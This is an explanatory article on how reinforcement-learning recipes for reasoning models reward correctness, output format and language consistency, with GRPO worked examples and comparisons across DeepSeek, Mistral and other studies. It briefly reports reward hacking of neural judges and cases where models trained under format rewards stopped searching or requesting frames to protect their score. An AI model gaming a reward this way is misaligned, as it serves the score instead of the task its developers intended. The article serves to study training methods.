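# Format, language-consistency and readability rewards in training reasoning models

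## What a correctness reward leaves unspecified

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers produce such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favour those that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In mathematics and programming, the main score is usually a correctness reward, which depends only on whether an automatic check finds the final answer right. Many published recipes add small rewards for following a required layout, keeping to one language or being readable. Discussions of the language rewards often confuse what a model loses when training stops it from switching languages midway with what it loses when it has to reason in a language it handles less well.

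OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how capable reasoning models could be, but OpenAI released neither the model's chains of thought nor its training recipe (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*). The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two models, R1-Zero and R1, and the difference between them is the clearest illustration of why developers add rewards beyond correctness.

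### How the training works

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" elicits some intermediate reasoning from a language model and improves its answers. But prompting doesn't change the model itself, and developers wanted to train models to reason this way by default.

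Developers can build it in through supervised fine-tuning. They collect worked examples, each a problem with a good response, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The examples are expensive, and Guo and colleagues argue that they can also limit a model, since solutions written by people tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from practising. Worked examples used to prepare a model for later reinforcement learning are called cold-start data.

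Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires only problems whose answers a program can check, not worked examples. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, although earlier work had used the idea for mathematics. Chatbot training had commonly relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples, is called zero RL. DeepSeek made R1-Zero this way.

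The checks are simple. For a mathematics problem, DeepSeek's program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For competition programming, it ran the submitted code against test cases, and for multiple-choice science questions, it checked whether the model chose the correct option. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did not use a neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because it had observed that models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's flaws, a failure known as reward hacking.

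### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it may mark a real find. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that DeepSeek used for both R1 models, therefore scores each response against other responses to the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ responses, the checker gives each a reward, and the algorithm computes for every response $i$ an advantage:

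$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, the mean is the average reward of the whole group, and std is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that average. A positive advantage marks a response that did better than its group, and a negative one a response that did worse. DeepSeek used groups of 16. With rewards of 1 and 0 only, the formula gives these values:

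| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

So a lone success on a hard problem has a far larger effect than each success when 15 of the 16 responses are right. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a training run that discards such groups. Zero RL therefore needs a base model that already guesses reasonably well, a point made by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

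The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. To keep training steady, clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of a response, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second large network to estimate how well a response is likely to do. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead, which saves memory and computation.

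The whole response shares a single advantage, so training reinforces an unproductive step in a successful chain of thought as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Kambhampati concludes from this that a reward for outcomes gives no grounds for thinking that the model has learned anything about the process.

### What falls outside the check

A model might give two responses to the same problem that both end in the correct answer. One is a page of tidy English. The other begins in English, switches to Chinese for the algebra, makes two false starts and returns to English for the last line. Both earn a reward of 1. The advantage depends on a response only through its reward, so both have the same advantage, and training reinforces both. The same would be true of a third response whose argument is wrong but whose answer happens to be right.

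The style of the reasoning can still change when the reward depends only on correctness. Suppose that eight of the 16 responses to a problem mix languages, and that five of those eight are correct, compared with four of the eight that don't mix. The mixed responses then have an average advantage of about +0.13 and the unmixed ones about −0.13, so training on this group pushes the model slightly towards mixing. A single lucky answer can cause this, and such effects should roughly cancel over many thousands of groups. But a real association between some way of writing and success would accumulate, and the correctness reward contains no term to counteract it.

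The penalty for moving away from the reference copy favours the model's earlier habits, but it constrained R1-Zero only weakly. DeepSeek gave it a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty only discouraged moving away from a recent version. Mistral removed the penalty, arguing that the model drifts a long way even with it.

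R1-Zero's reward had no term for length or self-correction, yet Guo and colleagues report that responses grew steadily longer during training and that the count of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. These changes probably helped the model find right answers, but the same process also produced the changes that readers complained about.

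### The case of R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in all. The prompt asked the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and the reward gave equal weight to correctness and to following this format. DeepSeek deliberately imposed no other constraints because it wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. Neither the prompt nor the reward specified a language.

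By its own measure the run was a great success. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year and a number as the answer to each. The metric was pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Individual attempts vary, so DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to every problem and averaged:

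$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of responses and $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Averaged over the problems, the score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, or from about five problems out of 30 to about 23. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Some texts from early 2025, among them *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% where DeepSeek's revised paper has 77.9%.

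These numbers are now out of date. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 edition of the same competition. But R1-Zero's recipe has lasted, along with the problem it exposed.

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. They suspect the mixing arose because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. The summary meant for the user also lacked detail, giving only the final answer.

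The foundation ARC Prize tested R1-Zero on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, and reported little to no evidence of incoherence in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). R1-Zero also scored close to R1, at 14% against 15.8%. This is compatible with DeepSeek's account, since DeepSeek said the fault appeared "occasionally", and ARC Prize looked at one kind of task and gave an impression of the text without measuring a rate. The fault seems to have been intermittent, which is about what one would expect if the reward didn't depend on it.

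Language mixing also appeared outside DeepSeek. When Mistral ran preliminary experiments without any language constraint, the outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. This was a nuisance to the user, but *Magistral* reports that the outputs were still coherent.

In a more recent counterexample, Tang and colleagues applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model, using only correctness and format rewards, and it produced chains of thought with numbered steps and intermediate checks. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred them to those of four strong competitors for clarity and logic. Their smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, needed a hand-designed reward to write in such a structured way. Scale may therefore produce some of the structure that the reward leaves unspecified. However, the training also included a stage that selected the shortest correct responses,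 cut redundant passages and retrained the base model on the result, which could account for part of the tidiness. A correctness reward also gives a model no incentive to keep writing clearly, even if it happens to do so.

### What the added rewards are for

The remedies fall into three kinds, depending on what the correctness reward leaves unspecified. A format reward gives the model credit for using a required layout, such as tags around the reasoning or a box around the answer. Its first purpose is to let the checker find the answer so that it can grade it. Tags also separate the reasoning for anyone who wants to study or hide it. The correctness reward depends on the format reward but not on the other two.

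A language-consistency reward encourages the model to write in the target language, normally the user's. Mistral made this a design principle for its model so that someone who asks a question in French can follow the reasoning in French. Readability rewards aim for text that people can follow, whatever its language. They are harder to define because no simple rule can tell a clear explanation from a muddled one. Tang and colleagues want readable reasoning so that people can verify it easily. DeepSeek's stated reason was that users find a response more engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person thinking.

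DeepSeek developed R1 to address R1-Zero's faults. It started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable cold-start examples, and then ran reinforcement learning with an added language-consistency reward. From the resulting model it collected about 600,000 correct and readable reasoning samples, added some 200,000 on other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

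On AIME 2024, the successive versions of R1 scored 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. The first fine-tuning lowered the score by almost 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples, and the later stages made up the loss. R1 had more data and more training than R1-Zero as well as different rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them or prove that making the reasoning readable doesn't reduce accuracy.

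## How format and tag rewards work, and what they do to accuracy

Almost any recipe with a correctness reward needs a rule about where the answer goes, so that the grading program can find it. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rewarding a model for following such rules helps or harms its accuracy. In at least one case, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the model learning when to stop writing.

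### What the program checks

R1-Zero had one of the simplest reward schemes, with equal weight on format and correctness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the prompt showed the layout once with placeholder text, and responses earned the format reward if they enclosed their reasoning in the thinking tags. For mathematics, the model also had to present its final answer in a specified way, such as inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

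R1-Zero therefore had an explicit incentive to follow the layout, the reward for the tags, and an implicit one, because an answer in the wrong place could be marked wrong however good the reasoning was. The implicit incentive exists wherever a program finds the answer by its position, even in recipes with no format reward.

Mistral's checks are stricter. *Magistral* sets them out in this order:

1. The response must start with an opening thinking tag and contain the matching closing tag, with exactly one such pair in the whole response.
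2. After the thinking, a response to a mathematics problem must give its final answer in a box. A response to a programming problem must contain at least one code block labelled with its programming language.
3. A response that fails any of these conditions gets a reward of 0, and grading stops there. A response that meets them all gets 0.1.
4. The program then extracts the answer. In mathematics it takes the last box and rewrites the contents in a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same quantity match. In programming it takes the first code block and runs it on 20 randomly chosen tests, with four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory for each.
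5. A correct answer adds 0.9, for a total of 1.

Under these rules, a wrong answer in a box scores 0.1, more than a correct answer without one, which scores 0. This perverse-looking ordering should have little effect, because the difference is small next to the 0.9 for being right and a model that nearly always uses the box will seldom leave a correct answer unboxed.

Mistral also penalized long responses. The penalty is zero until a response comes within a set distance of the maximum length, then grows linearly to 0.1 at the limit. Responses that hit the limit often fail the format check anyway because they have not reached their answer. The length penalty gives the model a gentler signal before that happens.

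Whether the grader takes the first or the last candidate answer can affect the reward. Taking the last box lets a model correct itself, but a model that boxes the correct answer and keeps writing can lose credit if it boxes another answer later.

### Learning to stop

A language model ends a response by producing a special end marker. Base models are bad at this because they are trained to continue text, so after solving one problem they tend to write another.

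Tang and colleagues compared two format rules that differed mainly in what they required at the end of a response. The loose rule required a pair of thinking tags followed by more text. The strict rule required the thinking tags, a pair of answer tags, and the end marker immediately after the closing answer tag. Under the loose rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the raw text contained endless garble after the answers. The strict rule fixed this, and the researchers used it in every stage of training. They ran the comparison on their 104-billion-parameter model, not the trillion-parameter one, because they had limited computing resources.

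The loose rule gave a correct answer the same reward whether or not garbled text followed it, so training did not discourage the garbled text. The method of updating the model may even have encouraged it. In their first training stage, Tang and colleagues added up the learning signal over all the tokens of a response (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) without dividing by its length. They did this so that long correct responses would count for more and the model would learn to reason at length, but garbled text after a correct answer also makes a response longer and so makes it count for more.

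The strict rule added both the answer tags and the stopping requirement. Given the garbled endings, the stopping requirement, rather than the tags, probably fixed the problem. Tang and colleagues say that only responses that ended properly earned any credit, but their reward formula simply adds a point for format to a point for correctness.

### Experiments in which the format reward did harm

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their normal reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format term. To test the effect of one, they also tried a reward that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

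Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker of the two models in this comparison, had trouble meeting the requirement. Its responses grew quickly early in training, its accuracy didn't improve, and the run collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B met the requirement from the start and did well for a while, but later its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much shorter.

Zeng and colleagues explain the damage by what happens to correct answers early on. Many base models can't follow the format reliably at first, so the penalty falls on good solutions that happen to lack a box. A small invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a model writes eight responses to a problem, the number that Zeng and colleagues sampled. Three are correct, but only one of these has a box. Five are wrong, and two of these have a box. GRPO then computes the following advantages, assuming that in the correctness-only case the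 program can find an answer without a box:

| Response | Number of responses | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, with −1 for a missing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 | +1.29 | +2.12 |
| Correct, no box | 2 | +1.29 | −0.71 |
| Wrong, boxed | 2 | −0.77 | +0.71 |
| Wrong, no box | 3 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

With the penalty, training discourages two of the three correct solutions and reinforces two wrong ones. It also treats all five responses without a box the same, right or wrong. For a model that seldom produces the box, the reward loses most of the information about which solutions are correct.

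This doesn't explain the later decline of Qwen-2.5-7B, which already used the box. The format penalty may have discouraged long reasoning, because a response that reaches the length limit before its final answer has no box and scores −1 instead of 0. That would fit the shorter chains of thought, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An experiment with a search agent measures the loss more clearly. The agent, trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, learned to answer two questions together by searching over several turns. In each turn it had to update a running summary and then write either a search query or the final answers, with each part inside its own tags. Its developers rewarded one version only for correct answers. In another version, a mistake with the tags ended the turn and brought a penalty of −1.

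The version with the penalty learned faster at first but finished with an exact-match score of 0.466, about a third lower than the 0.709 for the version without it. The score gives one point for each correct answer, so the maximum for a pair of questions is 2. The version with the penalty also wrote less, and its longest context averaged 515 tokens, compared with 640. The developers suspect that the penalty helped the model learn the structure quickly but left it less free to find good ways of reasoning within it.

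The version without a penalty learned to use the tags anyway, because an answer that the program couldn't read scored zero. Only about 55% of its actions were valid during the first 50 training steps, but the proportion rose as training went on. Around step 150 the agent began to search much less while its reward kept rising, perhaps because fewer searches meant fewer chances to make a format mistake. After step 200 it began to search more again, and the reward rose faster.

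*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline that did not reverse on its own. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames spread over the whole video, and can then request frames from a particular stretch, ask which frame corresponds to a given time, or answer the question. The researchers had already fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples to teach it how to write these requests. But when they added a format reward about as large as the correctness reward, the number of requests fell rapidly early in training.

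Their explanation is that answering at once was the safest way to earn the format reward. Every request was another opportunity for a format error, and an error meant a reward of zero. Some made-up numbers show why the size of the reward matters. Suppose that an immediate guess is right 30% of the time and always well formed. Three requests would raise accuracy to 50%, but each has a 10% chance of an error that forfeits everything, so the model gets through all three safely only 73% of the time. The expected rewards are then:

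| Format reward | Guessing at once | Making three requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

In this example, once the format reward exceeds about 0.24, guessing earns more reward on average than looking at the video, even if the model understands the task and the checker has no bugs.

He and colleagues dropped the format reward. A malformed request still ended the attempt and lost the model its correctness reward, so the model still had reason to write requests properly. They also added a bonus for certain requests, but only when the final answer was correct. Their model scored 56.1% on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about videos, compared with 27.8% for the model they started from. That improvement reflects the whole training method. The comparison with and without a format reward tracked how many requests the model made, so it is only indirect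 evidence about accuracy.

### Experiments in which it did not

Other researchers have kept format rewards and obtained good results. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer factual questions by imitating a search engine. The model writes a query inside search tags, then writes the search results from memory, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. They consider this structure crucial because it makes the model break a complicated question into smaller ones.

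Their reward penalizes format errors only slightly. A correct answer earns 1 with the right format and 0.9 without it, while a wrong answer earns 0.1 with the right format and 0 without it. On this scale, the correct solutions without the required format in the earlier eight-response example have an advantage of +1.21, and the wrong ones with it have −0.63, so correctness determines the direction of the update and format affects only its size.

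Training with this reward was stable. With it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 43.1% on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 38.6% after R1-style training with an ordinary reasoning prompt. The two methods used different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the format reward alone.

Here too, the models wrote shorter responses and searched less early in training, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the models adapting to the format. The 8-billion-parameter model later learned to break questions into parts and check its own reasoning. An early drop in response length and searching therefore need not be permanent, at least when the format reward is small.

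The format also had a benefit that accuracy during training doesn't measure. Its tags matched those of an agent with a real search engine, so Fan and colleagues could replace the imagined results with real ones without retraining. With up to three real searches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 30.2% to 47.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 43.1% to 35.5%, so a compatible format did not guarantee that the model could use the real results.

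*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded many formats in a single training run. It used 13 prompt templates for two of its models and 35 for a third. Some templates had the model reason inside tags, some had it check its work in a separate passage, and some imposed no structure apart from the final answer. The training program chose a random template for each problem and used it for every response in the group, so that GRPO compared only responses to the same instructions.

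The format reward ranged from 0 to 1, like the correctness reward. For a template with tags, the program checked for exact matches and gave partial credit if only some of the required tags were present. A missing or duplicated tag earned nothing. The program did not check the order of the tags, because the models tended to get that right without help. Lu and colleagues found counting tags sufficient and saw no need for elaborate pattern matching.

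With this method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.2% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.7% under ordinary GRPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.2%, compared with 42.6%. Training also remained stable for longer. The format rewards can't be credited with the whole gain, because the method's main idea is to vary the prompts. But Lu and colleagues report that without those rewards, the models ignored the templates' instructions and training still collapsed early, despite the varied prompts.

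### What could account for the difference

These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Starting model | Format rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, base | −1 for breaking the format | Longer responses, no improvement, collapse |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, base | −1 for breaking the format | Good at first, then lower accuracy and shorter reasoning |
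| Two-question search agent | Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1 and end of turn for wrong tags | 0.466, against 0.709 without the rule |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the requests | Reward about equal to correctness | Rapid fall in requests |
| Tang and colleagues | 104-billion-parameter base model | Response must end after the answer tags | End of runaway length |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters | 0.1 of the total reward | Steady training |
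| Lu and colleagues | Three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | Up to 1, with partial credit | Higher accuracy than GRPO, with varied prompts |

The effect of a format reward on accuracy may depend on how often the model follows the format at the start of training. If all the responses to a problem follow it, the format reward cancels out of their advantages, so it affects training only while some responses comply and others don't. A strong model may pass through this phase quickly, but a weak one can stay in it long enough to unlearn correct solutions, which is roughly what Zeng and colleagues describe for Llama-3.1-8B.

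But compliance at the start can't be the whole explanation. Qwen-2.5-7B used the box from the beginning, and He and colleagues had taught their model the format before reinforcement learning began. In both cases, the trouble may have been that doing more work raised the risk of a format error, so the format reward discouraged it. A model that can write one well-formed request may still make a mistake in a series of five, and a model that always boxes its answer may not reach the answer if it thinks for too long.

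The weight of a format reward affects how much accuracy the model loses. The recipes with a small format reward, those of Mistral and of Fan and colleagues, set it at a tenth of the total. In the harmful cases, the format reward or penalty was as large as the correctness reward. But weight alone doesn't explain the harm, because R1-Zero and the models of Lu and colleagues trained well with a format reward on the same scale as correctness. R1-Zero was a very large model with only one layout to learn. Lu and colleagues gave partial credit, so a response with one tag missing still earned some of the reward.

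Strictness is harder to judge because its effect depends on what the rule requires. Zeng and colleagues saw responses grow without any gain in accuracy under a strict rule, and Tang and colleagues saw the same under a loose one. These findings are compatible. Requiring a model to stop after its answer removes useless text without making the problem harder to solve, but requiring it to put the answer in a box can penalize an otherwise good solution. It seems reasonable to be strict about stopping and lenient about presentation, as long as the checker can still find the answer.

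Training Llama-3.1-8B with the box requirement and a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, with all else unchanged, could test much of this using fairly little compute. If the run no longer collapsed, the penalty's weight would be the main cause. If it still collapsed, the model's initial difficulty with the format would look more important.

Developers can also get a format without rewarding it. Zeng and colleagues gave their weaker models simpler prompts, because complex instructions often made training unstable. For some templates, Lu and colleagues began the response with the opening tag. A more common solution is to fine-tune the model on worked examples first, but this can reduce final accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions before reinforcement learning, it started with higher accuracy than the base model that hadn't been fine-tuned, but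 finished with lower accuracy. The loss was greater after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. They suggest that imitating short solutions made the model explore less, so examples with longer reasoning might do less damage.

### How much of an accuracy gain is learned format?

The implicit incentive to follow a format makes it hard to measure how much reasoning a model has learned. A base model can get a problem wrong because it can't solve it, or be marked wrong because it presents a correct answer in a way the checker misses. Reinforcement learning can correct both faults, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

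*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) mainly studies how a model's language changes during training, but it is also unusually useful for separating the two. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, with a reward for correctness only. The prompt contained two solved examples. Before this training, the models continued the pattern of the examples. After answering the question, they made up another question and answered it, and they repeated this until they reached the limit of 256 tokens. The program graded the last answer it found, which usually belonged to one of the made-up questions.

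Sullivan and Koller therefore counted the base models' successes in two ways. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the last answer was correct in 20% of cases. In another 41%, the model gave more than one answer and the first was correct. If the model had stopped after its first answer, it would have scored about 61%. After reinforcement learning, it scored 79%.

The reward therefore rose by 59 percentage points, and learning to stop could account for 41 of them:

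$$\frac{0.41}{0.79 - 0.20} \approx 0.69$$

Stopping accounts for 41 points, a little over two thirds of the gain. The remaining 18 points must have come from elsewhere, such as better arithmetic or more careful reading of the question. The 41% comes on top of the 20%, so subtracting 20 from 41 would understate the effect of stopping. Sullivan and Koller describe the method as a rough estimate. It assumes that the trained model still solves the problems the base model solved on its first answer, and a last answer can occasionally match by luck.

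The same calculation gives very different results for the other two models:

| Model | Base model, last answer | Base model, first of several answers | After RLVR | Share of the gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 29% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 18% |

The figures for Llama and Gemma are imprecise because they are based on scores of a few percent. But neither model had many correct answers to preserve, so neither could have gained much by stopping earlier. How much of what a model learns is format therefore depends on what the base model can already do, and open experiments with zero RL have usually used Qwen models.

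Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Sullivan and Koller fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, it reached 63%, barely above the 61% it would have scored without fine-tuning if it had stopped at the right moment. By this measure, the model learned little from the worked solutions beyond the format.

Another result for the same model and benchmark suggests how much the measured gain depends on the base model's score. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K by 18.7 points, from 55.7% to 74.4%. Sullivan and Koller's gain was 59 points when graded on the last answer, but only 18 if the base model gets credit for its first answers. The agreement between the two smaller gains may be partly luck, since the groups used different prompts and training problems. Even so, grading the base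 model in a way it hadn't yet learned to satisfy could easily make the reported gain three times as large.

Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how at least one model, Mistral-Small-24B, reasons, as well as how it formats its answers. Zeng and colleagues gave the model many attempts at each competition problem, before and after training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Extra attempts should greatly help a base model that often gets the format wrong, because if it can find a solution at all, it is likely to present one properly at least once in 128 attempts. Yet the trained model still led by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. The share of responses in which the model verified its work or backtracked also rose from almost zero to about half.

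A more direct test would be to train a model on the format reward alone. This reward doesn't depend on whether answers are right, so an improvement in accuracy would be good evidence that the base model could already solve more problems than its score reflected. Training a second copy on both the format and correctness rewards would then give an estimate of how much the correctness reward adds. Another precaution, which requires no training, is to cut off the base model's response after its first answer before grading it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that would have raised the starting score from 20% to about 61%.

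## How language-consistency rewards are computed

The language of a text is harder to check than the presence of a thinking tag, which a program can find by searching for a fixed string of characters. To reward a model for reasoning in one language, developers have to decide which language is the target, which parts of the response to examine, and how to recognise the language of each part. DeepSeek and Mistral made different choices, so the same response can receive nearly the full reward under one method and none under the other.

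### Counting words

DeepSeek counted words. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A chain of thought with 150 English words and 50 Chinese words scores 0.75 if the target language is English and 0.25 if the target is Chinese. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning problems and general questions. The language of the final answer doesn't affect the score.

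DeepSeek doesn't specify how its program splits text into words, which is difficult in Chinese because Chinese has no spaces between words. It is also unclear whether formulas, numbers and code count as words. Nor does DeepSeek specify how the program chooses the target language. It is probably the language of the question, because DeepSeek had a model translate the reasoning into that language when preparing the cold-start examples.

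All the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, so DeepSeek may never have needed a general rule. This also means R1 never gained or lost reward for its choice of language on questions in other languages, such as French. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in a third language. It suspects the base model's training text is the cause, as it did for R1-Zero's language mixing, but training on questions in only two languages could have contributed too.

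### Classifying whole texts

Mistral used a program that guesses the language of a whole text. *Magistral* describes the procedure:

1. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.
2. For every response, the training program took three texts, namely the problem, the thoughts and the answer. It removed code blocks and anything in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics.
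3. It ran a fastText classifier, a small and fast language identifier, on each of the three.
4. If all three had the same language, the response earned an extra 0.1. Otherwise it earned no bonus.

Mistral's system prompt also told the model to write its thoughts and summary "in the same language as the task posed by the user". The target language is therefore always the language of the problem, a detail DeepSeek left unspecified in its description.

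The translated problems matter as much as the classifier. If every problem were in English, a model that always reasoned in English would receive the bonus every time, and the bonus would cancel out of the advantages. With a French problem, a French response can receive a higher reward than an English one. Mistral reports that the trained model could reason in arbitrary languages, not just those in the training problems. This makes sense if the model learned to match the user's language, which both the reward and the prompt encourage.

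A fastText classifier is not very sensitive to a few foreign words, for a reason that is clear from its arithmetic. As *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) explains, the classifier represents each word $w_t$ by a vector $\mathbf{e}(w_t)$, a list of numbers built mostly from the short letter sequences in the word. It averages the vectors of all $T$ words and compares the average with a vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ for each language $\ell$:

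$$s_\ell = \mathbf{b}_\ell \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{e}(w_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{b}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{e}(w_t)$$

The language with the highest score $s_\ell$ becomes the label. The right-hand side shows that a text's score for a language is the average of its words' scores. Suppose a text has 190 English words, which favour English over Chinese by an average of $a$, and 10 Chinese words, which favour Chinese over English by an average of $c$. English then leads by $0.95a - 0.05c$, so the label changes to Chinese only if $c$ is more than 19 times $a$.

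### The same response under different rules

A developer could also ban foreign words completely. *Reinforcement Learning for Data-Efficient Code-Switched ASR* (2026) comes close with a model that transcribes speech alternating between two languages. During training, a transcript earned a small bonus only if every character, apart from digits, punctuation and spaces, came from a script used by either language. The researchers wanted to stop the model from inserting characters from an unrelated script, which it had done in 18% of the samples in non-Latin scripts.

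The following table compares this kind of ban, applied to the words of the chain of thought, with DeepSeek's and Mistral's rewards. It assumes that the target language is the language of the problem, and that the ban gives 1 to a response that doesn't violate it and 0 to any other.

| Problem | Chain of thought | Answer | Proportion of words | Mistral's classifier | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
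| English | 190 English words, 10 Chinese | English | 0.95 | Probably 0.1, the full bonus | 0 |
| French | 200 English words | English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 200 French words | English | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The all-English response to a French problem receives no reward under any of the three rules, even though it doesn't mix languages. It would receive the full reward if the target were whichever language the response mostly used. "Language consistency" can therefore refer to two different rewards, one for matching the user's language and one for not mixing languages. The two are nearly equivalent on English problems given to a model that prefers English. On French problems, only the reward for matching the user's language trains the model to reason in French, which it may handle less well.

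The rules also differ in what a model can learn from them. Suppose that four responses to an English problem contain 0, 5, 10 and 20 Chinese words out of 200. The proportion rule gives them 1, 0.975, 0.95 and 0.90, so each reduction in Chinese raises the reward. The classifier probably labels all four as English, so removing the Chinese would not raise the reward. The ban rewards only the response with no Chinese and gives the other three 0. If every response in the group contained a foreign word, they would all get 0 and the model would learn nothing about language from them.

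Other recipes check different parts of the output. *R3S* (2026) requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be in the target language, with no partial credit. *ReasonXL* (2026) scores the two separately with fastText, weighting the reasoning at 0.6 and the remaining text at 0.4. Under *ReasonXL*, the table's example of French reasoning with an English answer would earn about 0.6 of the available language reward, rather than all or none of it.

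### Problems with counting words

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which covers small models trained on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese, explains its word count in more detail than DeepSeek does. The researchers' program removes LaTeX, splits the remaining text with simple rules, and discards tokens made up of mathematics or symbols. It then assigns each token that is left to a language by its characters. For example, Cyrillic letters count as Ukrainian and Latin letters as English. Tokens that combine English letters with another script go into a separate category.

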